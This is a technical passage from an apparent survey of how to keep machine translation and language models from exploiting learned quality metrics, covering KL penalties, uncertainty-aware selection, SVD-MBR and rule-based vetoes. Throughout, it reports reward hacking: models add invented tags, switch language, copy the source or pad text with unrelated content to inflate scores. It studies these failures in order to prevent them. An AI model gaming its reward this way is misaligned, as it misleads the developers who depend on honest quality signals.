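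The experiment doesn't settle which repair is better, because Yan and colleagues tested both on only one language pair and judged them only with automatic metrics. They also didn't combine the two. The mixed loss needs human translations but no extra metric calls. An ensemble takes more compute, but with reference-free metrics it also works on text that nobody has translated. Developers still use both ideas. TranslateGemma's training combined several rewards, and some language-model training adds a likelihood term on ordinary text.

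### The KL penalty

Most current reinforcement learning that uses an anchor ties the model to its own starting point instead of to human translations. The usual objective, as given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, is the one from the previous section: the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. Here, though, the developer pursues it by changing the model's parameters, and $\beta$ is called the KL coefficient. In practice, if $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $p$ is the base model, the penalty on each token $y_t$ is roughly

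$$
\beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)
$$

In the sampling example, the base model gave the wrong hour, "6", a probability of 0.015. If training raised this to 0.60, the KL penalty would be $3.7\beta$ each time the model wrote that token. The penalty would be the same for a good but unusual word whose probability rose by the same factor.

The less probable a bad output was under the base model, the more strongly the KL penalty discourages it. The invented figures below compare three changes a model might learn, using a metric that runs from 0 to 1. A model that always writes the same text has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the base model, where $p$ is the base model's probability of writing that text. Each change improves the objective only if $\beta$ is below the metric gain divided by the divergence.

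| What the model learns | Metric gain | KL divergence | Pays off if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| To translate better | 0.05 | 10 | 0.005 |
| To always write the hotel review | 0.15 | 60 | 0.0025 |
| To always copy the source | 0.15 | 6.9 | 0.022 |

A $\beta$ between 0.0025 and 0.005 rules out the hotel review and still allows better translation. But any $\beta$ large enough to rule out copying the source would also prevent better translation, because the base model already copies the source once in a thousand attempts. In a 2026 run by Liu and colleagues, a small KL penalty did not prevent a collapse of this kind.

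The same $\beta$ also penalizes divergence by different amounts in different training algorithms. Group relative policy optimization divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ but doesn't rescale the penalty, so one unit of divergence counts as much as $\beta\sigma$ metric points. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is 0.02 points when $\sigma$ is 2 and 0.001 points when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the metric when a group's candidates score almost the same, which is also when the differences between them are most likely to be noise.

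*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) found that removing this division reduced exploitation in image generator training. It wasn't enough by itself, because scores on metrics outside the objective still fell below the base model's.

The algorithm also clips large changes in an output's probability. It measures these changes against a recent version of the model, so clipping slows the drift without limiting how far the model can drift in total.

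### Too little and too much

*Translation with Thought* (2026) varied the coefficient $\beta$ while training a model to reason before translating. With $\beta = 0$, outputs became much shorter and less informative. Values of 0.001 and 0.005 gave the best quality scores. At 0.02 and 0.05, quality fell slightly and output length became less stable. These values can't simply be reused with a different reward.

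*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) used a similar range, from 0 to 0.05, for Basque and Traditional Chinese to test whether the penalty or the reward's limited ability to tell translations apart was holding quality back. The listed evaluation measures are all automatic, and the main one is chrF++.

Experiments with general language models show the penalty's drawbacks more clearly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the format and compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a small language model acting as judge. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last row shows their own method, described below.

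| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the smaller model did 8 points worse when the KL penalty was added, and the larger one did no better. With the judge, the larger model collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it. In the unregularized runs with the judge, models had learned to raise their scores by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

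This helps explain why developers disagree about the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without it and Kimi K2 with it. Many of the successful runs without the penalty used rewards based on rules that are hard to exploit. A learned translation metric is more like the judge, so those runs are weak evidence for dropping the penalty in translation.

But the penalty doesn't always help against an unreliable judge either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer general requests, with a 14-billion-parameter judge supplying the reward and a much larger model as the standard of true quality. Exploitation was similar at penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had also found no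 measurable benefit in true reward. One possible reason for the difference is that strange brackets and tags are improbable under the base model, whereas the flaws that this judge rewarded may have been more ordinary.

### Outputs that the base model finds equally likely

He and colleagues show from the formula for the tilted distribution that if the base model gives two outputs the same probability, only the reward can make one more likely than the other after training. Suppose the base model gives a correct and an incorrect translation 5% each, and the metric scores them 85 and 89. With $\beta = 2$, the trained model should write the incorrect one $e^{4/2}$, or 7.4, times as often. With $\beta = 20$, it should still write it 1.2 times as often. A stronger penalty brings the two probabilities closer but never makes the correct translation more likely than the incorrect one.

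Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a broader version for pass/fail rewards. They assume that the automatic check passes every correct output and also some incorrect ones. If the correct outputs were incorrect and the incorrect ones that pass were correct, the check would still pass the same outputs, so training would go exactly the same way. An update that makes the incorrect outputs that pass rarer in the original case would make correct outputs rarer in the swapped case. So no penalty computed only from the model and the check can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct outputs.

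They also derive what the KL penalty does guarantee. If training starts at the base model, with an initial pass rate of $P_0$, and follows the exact gradient, then

$$
\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{1-P_0}{\beta}, \qquad |h - h_0| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}
$$

where $h$ is the probability of an accepted error and $h_0$ is its value under the base model. With $P_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the divergence could be as high as 10, and the bound on the change in $h$ is 2.2. That means nothing for a probability. To guarantee that errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points, $\beta$ would have to be 25, or 500 times as large. Smaller values may well work in practice, but this theorem doesn't promise it.

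Moya and colleagues show that additional information can remove the obstacle. They have someone audit a sample of the accepted outputs, then use the labels to push the model away from the errors. Translation scores are graded instead of pass/fail, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the argument about swapped outputs still holds for translations with equal scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it.

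### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep training in regions where the reward is more reliable, without holding the model near its starting point. They argue that an exploit often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change to the model causes a large drop in reward. Their objective penalizes steepness:

$$
\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2
$$

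$J$ is the expected reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the extra term, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same outputs. If the two gradients differ a lot, the surface is sharply curved. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the outputs.

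Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four columns of the table above. It also did better on general requests, where a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers was 59.2% with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. But GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preferences behind the reward and judged the final answers, so this result has no independent check.

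Periodically making the current model the new anchor is simpler and had a similar effect. On summarization, it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed $\beta$ matched it. But with the strongest model tested, it made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

None of these experiments involved translation, and no model had more than 3 billion parameters. The theory also assumes that outputs vary continuously, but sentences are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favor an exploit that lies on a flat region instead of a peak. The hotel review could be such an exploit, since BLEURT gave it a high score against any reference and small changes to its wording seem to have made little difference to the score.

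### Penalizing only the suspicious outputs

A penalty on every output also holds back real improvements. He and colleagues therefore apply it only to the outputs whose rewards look least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. To find these outputs, they compare each output's rank on the reward being optimized with its rank on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the main reward but only 30% and 40% on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. They also reset the anchor from time to time.

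The table shows their results for an image generator trained to render text correctly. HPSv3 is a learned measure of human preference that was not used in training. The last row leaves out an additional component that rewards variety.

| Training, 600 steps | Text accuracy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
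| Selective penalty with resets, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 |

The selective penalty kept most of the gain in accuracy and avoided more than half of the fall in HPSv3. The ordinary penalty protected HPSv3 better but gave up more accuracy, so the choice between them depends on how much each measure matters. A version for translation could compare MetricX with chrF and a metric from another family, but results from images are weak evidence about whether it would work.

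### Testing the coefficient with human ratings

No published translation study appears to have had people rate the output of models trained with different KL coefficients. Such a study would take more compute than tuning the weight at decoding time, because each coefficient needs its own training run.

A small study could train with $\beta = 0$ and two or three larger values, save checkpoints from each run, and have raters compare the checkpoints' translations of the same source texts. It should compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence as well as after equal numbers of steps. A larger $\beta$ slows the model's drift, so after the same number of steps it may look safer only because the model has changed less. If ratings are the same at equal divergence, stopping the unpenalized run earlier would have worked just as well.

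## Penalizing uncertain or unstable scores

A KL penalty discourages all departures from the base model, even those the metric scores accurately. Conservative scoring instead lowers a candidate's score when that score is uncertain, so a reliably good translation can rank above one with a higher but less certain score. This method requires an estimate of how wrong the metric might be, but that estimate may also be wrong.

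### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Suppose each candidate has several scores, for example from separately trained copies of one metric. Let $\mu(y)$ be their average and $\sigma(y)$ their standard deviation. The rule selects

$$
\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; \mu(y) - k\,\sigma(y)
$$

where $k \ge 0$ sets the degree of caution. In an invented example, five copies of a metric score two of the Ulm translations. They give A, which has the right hour, 86, 86, 84, 82 and 82. They give B, which reads better but has the wrong hour, 95, 89, 88, 87 and 81. A's average is 84 with a standard deviation of 2, and B's is 88 with a standard deviation of 5.

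| k | A | B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 88 | B |
| 1 | 82 | 83 | B |
| 2 | 80 | 78 | A |

A wins once $k$ is larger than the difference in averages divided by the difference in standard deviations, here 4/3.

Penalizing uncertainty can help even a developer who cares only about average quality. The first section gave the share of a candidate's lead that can be expected to be real, $\lambda = \operatorname{Var}(q)/(\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e))$. If some scores are less certain than others, each candidate has its own $\lambda$. Suppose quality in the pool averages 78 with a standard deviation of 4, and the average scores above, 84 for A and 88 for B, have likely errors of 2 and 5 points. Then $\lambda$ is 0.80 for A and 0.39 for B. A's expected quality is 78 + 0.80 × 6 = 82.8, and B's is 78 + 0.39 × 10 = 81.9, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

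Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, a study of how to choose among a chatbot's replies when people disagree about them, derive the same rule from statistics. If $n$ people independently rate each of $K$ replies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every reply's true average is at least

$$
\hat{\mu} - c\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}
$$

minus a small term that is the same for all replies, where $c$ is a constant. The penalty should therefore grow with the pool, though slowly. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 4 candidates to 256 raises it by about 40%. But the guarantee assumes independent human ratings, and a hundred scores from one network are not a hundred raters. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that scores from reward models don't inherit it.

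### Estimating a metric's uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways of getting several COMET scores for the same translation. The first scores each translation 100 times with dropout left on at a rate of 10%. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units and is normally used only during training. The second method trains five copies of COMET from different random starting points. Dropout needs only one trained model, but scoring 128 candidates takes 12,800 passes through the network, compared with 640 for five copies.

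One of their examples has two Russian translations of "That's not going to work". The worse one means roughly that something isn't willing to work. On a scale where 0 is about average, a human rater gave it −0.82, but COMET gave it 0.59, only 0.46 below its score for the correct translation. The uncertainty-aware version gave the bad translation a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22 and the good one an interval from 0.67 to 1.37. The lower ends are 1.59 apart, so a cautious rule that scored each translation by its lower end would separate the two much more clearly.

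A network can also learn to predict its own uncertainty in a single pass. Zerva, Glushkova and Rei (2022), in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, trained versions of COMET to do this. In one version, the network outputs a variance along with the score. In another, a second model learns from held-out ratings to predict how far the first model's score will be from the human one. They report better uncertainty estimates than with dropout or several copies of the network, using much less computation.

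Zou and colleagues measure instability instead. They reword each reply several times without changing its style, score every version and take the standard deviation of the scores. Sixteen rewordings added 3.2% to the total running time, because generating the replies took most of it. They warn that the method can miss a flaw when rewording preserves the feature that earns the undeserved reward. In the Ulm example, every paraphrase of B would still include 6 p.m.

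### Conformal intervals

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if, for example, 90% of human scores fall inside its 90% intervals. Zerva and Martins (2023) found in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* that COMET's intervals were often far too narrow, and they used conformal prediction to correct them.

1. Collect about 1,000 translations with human ratings that the metric has not been trained on.
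2. For each one, divide the distance between the human and the metric score by half the width of the stated interval.
3. Sort these ratios and take roughly the 90th percentile, $\hat{q}$.
4. Multiply the width of every new interval by $\hat{q}$.

If the new translations are exchangeable with the rated ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the corrected intervals contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average, whatever the distribution of the errors.

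A 90% interval based on a normal distribution extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean, so selecting by its corrected lower end is the same as setting $k = 1.64\,\hat{q}$.

| Source of the interval | Human scores inside the original 90% interval | $\hat{q}$ | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 100 passes | 23.8% | 8.01 | 13.1 |
| Five trained copies | 29.1% | 7.06 | 11.6 |
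| Predicted variance | 82.2% | 1.31 | 2.1 |
| Predicted error | 86.2% | 1.14 | 1.9 |

After the correction, coverage was between 89.9% and 91.3% for all four. A $k$ of 1 or 2 therefore gives very different degrees of caution depending on where $\sigma$ comes from, and with dropout it gives hardly any.

The correction multiplies every candidate's $\sigma$ by the same number, so it can help set $k$ but can't improve the estimate of which candidates' scores are uncertain. It may also set $k$ too high, because the intervals have to cover the noise in individual human ratings as well as the metric's error, and rater noise isn't a reason to prefer one candidate over another.

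Selecting a translation for its high score also breaks the guarantee, because the selected translation is no longer exchangeable with those used for calibration. If errors are symmetric, about 5% of ordinary translations, or about six in a pool of 128, have a true quality below the lower end of their interval. The metric overrates these translations, so a search for high scores is more likely to pick them.

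Coverage was worst for the translations that matter most here. When people rated a translation very low, at or below −1.5, fewer than half of the corrected dropout intervals contained the human score. Zerva and Martins tried calculating a separate $\hat{q}$ for each quality level. The same approach worked well for language pairs, but coverage for the worst translations stayed well below 90%. They suspect this is because a new translation has no human score yet, so its level has to be chosen from its predicted score. An overrated translation would then get the correction for the wrong level.

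### Calibration has had more testing than selection

Researchers working on translation metrics have tested calibration much more than resistance to exploitation. Neither Glushkova and colleagues nor Zerva and Martins used their uncertainty estimates to choose among a model's candidate translations.

In the closest test, Glushkova and colleagues tried to find the worst 2% of English-to-German translations, as judged by MQM. They ranked translations by the estimated probability that quality was below a threshold. With longer lists of suspects, this found more of the bad translations than ranking by COMET's score or by the average over the dropout passes. But the translations came from ordinary competing systems and had not been selected by a search that favours the ones COMET overrates.

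Their estimates were also only loosely related to errors. Against MQM ratings, the correlation between $\sigma$ and the size of the error was between 0.26 and 0.41. Against direct assessments, which are noisier, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.48 depending on the language pair and method. A penalty based on $\sigma$ will therefore often penalize accurately scored translations and miss overrated ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) accounts for uncertainty about the translation model's weights in its selection rule. This addresses the risk that the pseudo-references are unrepresentative, but not errors in the utility metric.

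### Evidence from reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested conservative selection directly on language models. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. A much larger reward model served as the standard of true quality and labelled the training data. Some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

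With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates, true quality never fell with either conservative rule, but it did fall with plain averaging when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced exploitation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing exploitation took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

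These conditions favour an ensemble because random label flips don't consistently reward any particular flaw, whereas a translation metric's blind spots are systematic. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences, also tried the average minus the standard deviation, but still found exploitation that their ensembles didn't stop.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, need only one reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. They then subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward, which penalizes unusual answers because the network predicts their features poorly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model chose from 512 candidates. The last column shows the results of choosing the answer with the smallest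 prediction error, regardless of reward.

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

A program can check whether an answer is correct, so this is good evidence that the penalty reduces exploitation. The penalty also helped on the other two tests, even though the small network had been trained only on GSM8K answers. But on those tests the system did best when it didn't use the reward at all. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical answers, as with the likelihood anchors in an earlier section.

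The reward model's features still matter. When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict the features of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9% with 512 candidates. For translation, one could train a small network to predict COMET's features. It might well have caught the Chinese text that scored highest in the search for an Icelandic translation, but it would probably miss a translation that gives the wrong hour, because such a sentence looks typical.

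People rated the selected outputs in the study by Zou and colleagues. The table gives the average rating of chatbot replies and the average over the worst 10% of prompts.

| Selection rule | Average rating | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| Dropout-based uncertainty | 7.73 | 7.19 |
| Penalty from Yu and colleagues | 7.82 | 7.15 |
| Risk-averse rule | 7.84 | 7.36 |
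| Least disputed of the near-best | 8.08 | 7.62 |

The risk-averse rule in the fourth row replaces the average with a value that counts low scores more heavily. The last row is a two-stage version that first keeps the candidates whose risk-averse scores are close to the best, then picks the one with the smallest $\sigma$. The first stage limits how much apparent quality the rule can give up for certainty.

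All the cautious rules beat ordinary selection, and they helped more on the worst prompts than on the average one. In the human-rated setting, however, the methods chose replies using scores from one group of raters, and a second group judged the result. A translation system has no human scores to use when it selects an output. Raters also often disagree about a chatbot's reply because their tastes differ, whereas a translation metric's score is in doubt because the metric may have failed to detect an error.

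### Worst-case selection

Taking the lowest score from several metrics applies the worst-rank idea to the scores themselves. The scores must first be on a common scale, or the minimum will always come from the metric with the lowest numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions when the model is trained on preferences.

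The lowest score is also noisy. If five metrics have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the average has 20% of one metric's error variance and the minimum has about 45%. When none of the metrics is badly wrong, taking the minimum just makes selection less precise. That may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than their other rules, and why selection by worst rank did poorly in Kovacs and colleagues' translation tests.

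Zou and colleagues use a compromise between the two. With $M$ scores $v_m$, it is

$$
-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\gamma v_m}\right)
$$

which approaches the average as $\gamma$ goes to zero and the minimum as it grows. In the earlier ensemble example, the translation with the wrong hour had normalized scores of 1.26, 1.21 and −1.60. Their average is 0.29 and their minimum is −1.60. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives −0.61.

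Penalizing candidates whose scores vary a lot between pseudo-references could make MBR decoding risk-averse in the same way, but that variation mostly reflects disagreement among the model's samples. In the flight example, where three of four samples shared a mistranslation, the standard deviation is 10.9 for the wrong translation's scores and 13.0 for the correct one's. With $k = 1$, the wrong translation's lead grows from 10 points to about 12, because the correct translation is in the minority and receives the larger penalty.

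Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, consider a different kind of uncertainty, about what a good output should do. In their tutoring task, several teaching strategies may suit the same student. A classifier estimates the probability of each strategy, and conformal prediction keeps a set of plausible ones. They compared two rules for choosing a reply. One picks the reply with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. The other finds each reply's lowest utility across the strategies in the set and picks the reply for which it is highest.

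On a separate reward model, a random sample scored 0.858, averaging scored 0.892 and worst-case selection scored 0.809. The sets contained 77% of the possible strategies on average, and more than half the time they included giving a generic reply or telling the student the solution. These strategies had the lowest utility, so the worst-case rule kept selecting the best generic or solution-telling reply. In a second task, writing reviews of scientific papers, the worst-case rule usually beat random sampling, but it got worse as the pool grew from 16 candidates to 192, while averaging improved. No people rated the outputs in either task.

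Translation has similar ambiguities. German has an informal and a formal word for "you", and the English question "Are you ready?" doesn't show which is right. In the invented scores below, the informal reading has a probability of 80%.

| Translation | If informal is right | If formal is right | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bist du bereit?" (informal) | 95 | 50 | 86 | 50 |
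| "Sind Sie bereit?" (formal) | 50 | 95 | 59 | 50 |
| "Kann es losgehen?" ("Can we start?") | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Averaging selects the informal version. The worst-case rule selects the vaguer question, which is slightly wrong under every reading. That choice would be reasonable if addressing someone too informally were a serious mistake. If the context makes the formal reading implausible enough to drop from the set, both rules select the informal version.

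### Removing erratic scores with SVD-MBR

SVD-MBR, the alternative to ensembles introduced earlier, smooths the table of MBR scores and does not need an uncertainty estimate. Soetedjo and colleagues apply it in five steps.

1. Score every candidate against every pseudo-reference with the utility metric.
2. Subtract the average of the whole table from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the whole table. This doesn't change the ordinary MBR winner. Standardizing each row separately would give every candidate the same average.
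3. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of components. Each component consists of one number per candidate multiplied by one number per pseudo-reference.
4. Keep only the strongest one, two or three components and add them up to get a smoothed table.
5. Average each row of the smoothed table and output the candidate with the highest average.

With one component, this amounts to a weighted form of MBR decoding, in which a pseudo-reference counts for more if its scores follow the main pattern. The table below shows invented scores for three candidates, with the average subtracted. I left out division by the standard deviation because it would rescale every number equally.

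| Candidate | Ref. 1 | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Ref. 4 | Plain average | Average after smoothing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| R | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.63 | −1.79 |

Q wins ordinary MBR decoding because of one high score against the fourth pseudo-reference. In the decomposition, that pseudo-reference gets 0.48 times the weight of each of the others, and P wins. This is an improvement if Q's high score was a fluke. But if the fourth pseudo-reference was the only sample with the right meaning, the method gives the least weight to the one reliable comparison. It therefore shares the main weakness of MBR decoding, which is that it can choose wrongly when most samples contain the same mistake.

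Soetedjo and colleagues tested this on the same pools of 256 English-to-German candidates as before. To summarize the effect on the off-target metrics, they standardized each metric's scores across decoding methods and averaged them. The table shows the change in this average from ordinary MBR decoding, using 256 pseudo-references. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Utility metric | One component | Two components | Three components |
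|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +0.210* | +0.124* | +0.063 |
| BERTScore | +0.086* | +0.039* | +0.060* |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060* | +0.014 |
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |

BLEURT gained most, and BLEU gained nothing at any setting. One likely reason is that BLEU's scores share less of a common pattern. The first component accounted for 76.5% of the variation in COMET's tables but only 48.4% in BLEU's, so reducing a BLEU table to a few components discards more real information.

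The gains are small in metric points. With BLEURT as the utility metric and one component, BLEU rose by 0.56 points and COMET by 0.11, while BLEURT fell by 1.01. Ordinary MBR decoding had lowered BLEU by 1.38 points compared with not using MBR, so the method recovered about 40% of that loss.

Individual translations changed more. For "My water heater is set pretty low", ordinary MBR decoding with COMET chose a German sentence meaning that the water temperature was quite low, while SVD-MBR chose one that translated the word "set". But with BLEU as the utility metric, SVD-MBR rendered a question about paying "any duties or customs" as "Muss ich Zölle oder Zölle bezahlen?", which repeats the word for customs duties. Ordinary MBR decoding used two different words, and BLEU gave both versions the same score.

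No humans rated these translations, so the gains are only weak evidence of better quality. Soetedjo and colleagues leave an MQM evaluation to future work. The decomposition should take little compute compared with the 65,536 metric calls needed to fill the table of scores.

### Confident agreement on the same mistake

Disagreement between copies of a metric reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose all five copies miss the wrong hour in translation B and score it 89, 89, 88, 87 and 87. B's average is still 88, but its standard deviation falls to 1. With $k = 2$, B scores 86 and A still scores 80, so the penalty increases B's lead from 4 points to 6.

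The copies can agree closely even when their average is far off, as the formula from the ensemble section shows. The error variance of the average is $(c + (1-c)/K)s^2$, but the expected variance among the copies' scores is only $(1-c)s^2$. With five copies and $c = 0.5$, these are $0.6s^2$ and $0.5s^2$, so $\sigma$ is a fair guide to the error. With $c = 0.9$, they are $0.92s^2$ and $0.1s^2$, so the error is typically about three times $\sigma$.

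Copies trained on the same data are likely to have a high $c$. Eisenstein and colleagues show an example in which every reward model in the ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Two of their reward models that were pretrained separately picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, but even these had learned from the same human preferences.

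Dropout has the same problem, because all of its passes use the same trained network. A model that predicts its own error can do better in principle, since it learns from cases where the metric and the raters disagreed. It still needs enough training examples of each type of translation error, and the WMT ratings contain few translations with, say, a deleted negation.

A developer can test for this before choosing $k$ by reusing the damaged translations suggested earlier for checking an ensemble. For each kind of damage, the developer records whether it lowers $\mu$ and whether it raises $\sigma$. If it does neither, no value of $k$ will make the rule reject that error.

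## Adding explicit checks for language, length and coverage

When every copy of a metric gives a bad translation the same high score, comparing the copies won't reveal the error, but a separate program sometimes can. A language identifier can check whether the output is in the requested language, a length count can show that half a paragraph is missing, and a word aligner can look for a counterpart to each source word. These tools measure translation quality poorly, but they catch several gross failures that learned metrics miss.

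### Failures that metrics overlook

A QE metric's input doesn't specify the target language, and even a metric given a reference in the right language can still score a translation in the wrong language highly. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored English-to-Russian translations against Russian references, then replaced the translations with ones of the same sentences into other languages. The Russian translations averaged 0.853, the Ukrainian 0.797 and the Chinese 0.536. Fluent but unrelated Russian sentences averaged 0.463, and empty strings 0.316.

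The reference-free version of COMET can score an empty output above a real translation of the same source. In German to English, this happened for 8 of 550 translations. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a score of zero to any output that is empty or in the wrong language.

MetricX-24 has the same weakness. Its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model should have translated an English sentence into Chinese. An English paraphrase of the sentence scored −0.66, close to perfect, and a Japanese translation scored −3.59.

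### Vetoes and added scores

A check can either reject an output regardless of its metric score or add a score of its own, which the metric can outweigh. Rejection suits failures that make a translation useless, such as output in the wrong language, while an added score suits properties that vary by degree, such as the share of source words with a counterpart in the translation.

In selection, a veto removes failing candidates from the pool. In the earlier search for an Icelandic translation, it would have removed the mostly Chinese text that was selected from 1,024 candidates. The system also needs a fallback, such as the greedy translation, in case no candidate passes.

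A veto can weaken the training signal in group relative policy optimization, which divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight outputs have rewards around 12, with a standard deviation of 1, and a veto gives the eighth −25. The standard deviation rises to about 12, so a one-point difference between two acceptable translations counts for about a twelfth as much. If all eight outputs fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that sentence. This would happen in 66% of groups for a model that writes in the right language 5% of the time.

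A limit on length ratio can reject correct translations of short texts. "Thank you" is 1.8 times as long as the German "Danke" in characters, so a limit of 1.5 would reject it. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing page images, avoids this by adding 250 characters to both lengths before comparing them. Adding even 20 characters would lower the ratio for "Danke" to 1.16.

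The OCRia-1 reward subtracts points when an output is too long. When an output is too short, the reward instead reduces the credit for its content, because subtracting points could give an empty output a higher reward than half a page.

### Length and language rules against a QE reward

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fixes training on quality estimation (QE) scores by adding checks that can override the score. The training algorithm draws eight translations of each source sentence, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model on it. In one Chinese-to-English example, a correct translation of a heading about drinking whisky got a reward of 2.84, while a translation that added five tips on responsible drinking got 5.60 and a translation into German got 4.58.

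Such errors were rare early in training but could surge later, because each one that scored highest became a training example. He et al. therefore gave a reward of minus infinity to any output in the wrong language or with an implausible ratio of output length to source length. An infinite penalty works here because the algorithm only picks the highest-scoring output, but it would break an algorithm that averages the rewards.

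The table shows results for NLLB, a multilingual translation model, averaged over four directions among English, Ukrainian and Czech. The reward was a reference-free version of COMET.

| Training | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before QE training | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| QE reward alone | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| QE reward with both vetoes | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

Without the vetoes, COMET rose while BLEURT and chrF collapsed, and He and colleagues found many outputs in the wrong language. Like the QE metric, COMET evidently failed to penalize these errors. With the vetoes, all three scores improved. On the same language pairs, a Llama 2 model trained with the same reward didn't collapse, and the vetoes barely lowered its BLEURT score, from 69.6 to 69.5.

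Professional translators compared the Llama 2 model's translations from before and after training with vetoes. They rated the translations from after training better or equal in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. They didn't see output from the same training without vetoes, so their ratings don't show how much the vetoes contributed.

He and colleagues set strict length limits, covering only the most common 50% of length ratios in each language pair's training data, so about half of those translations would have failed the check. This is tolerable when the algorithm needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight, but the same limits would reject far too many finished translations if used as a filter.

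The rules also can't detect a fluent but made-up translation of normal length. With a different QE metric, UniTE, NLLB's BLEURT score on the better-resourced languages fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rules and to 60.5 with them. He et al. suspect that the model was exploiting errors unrelated to length or language.

### A language check tested alone

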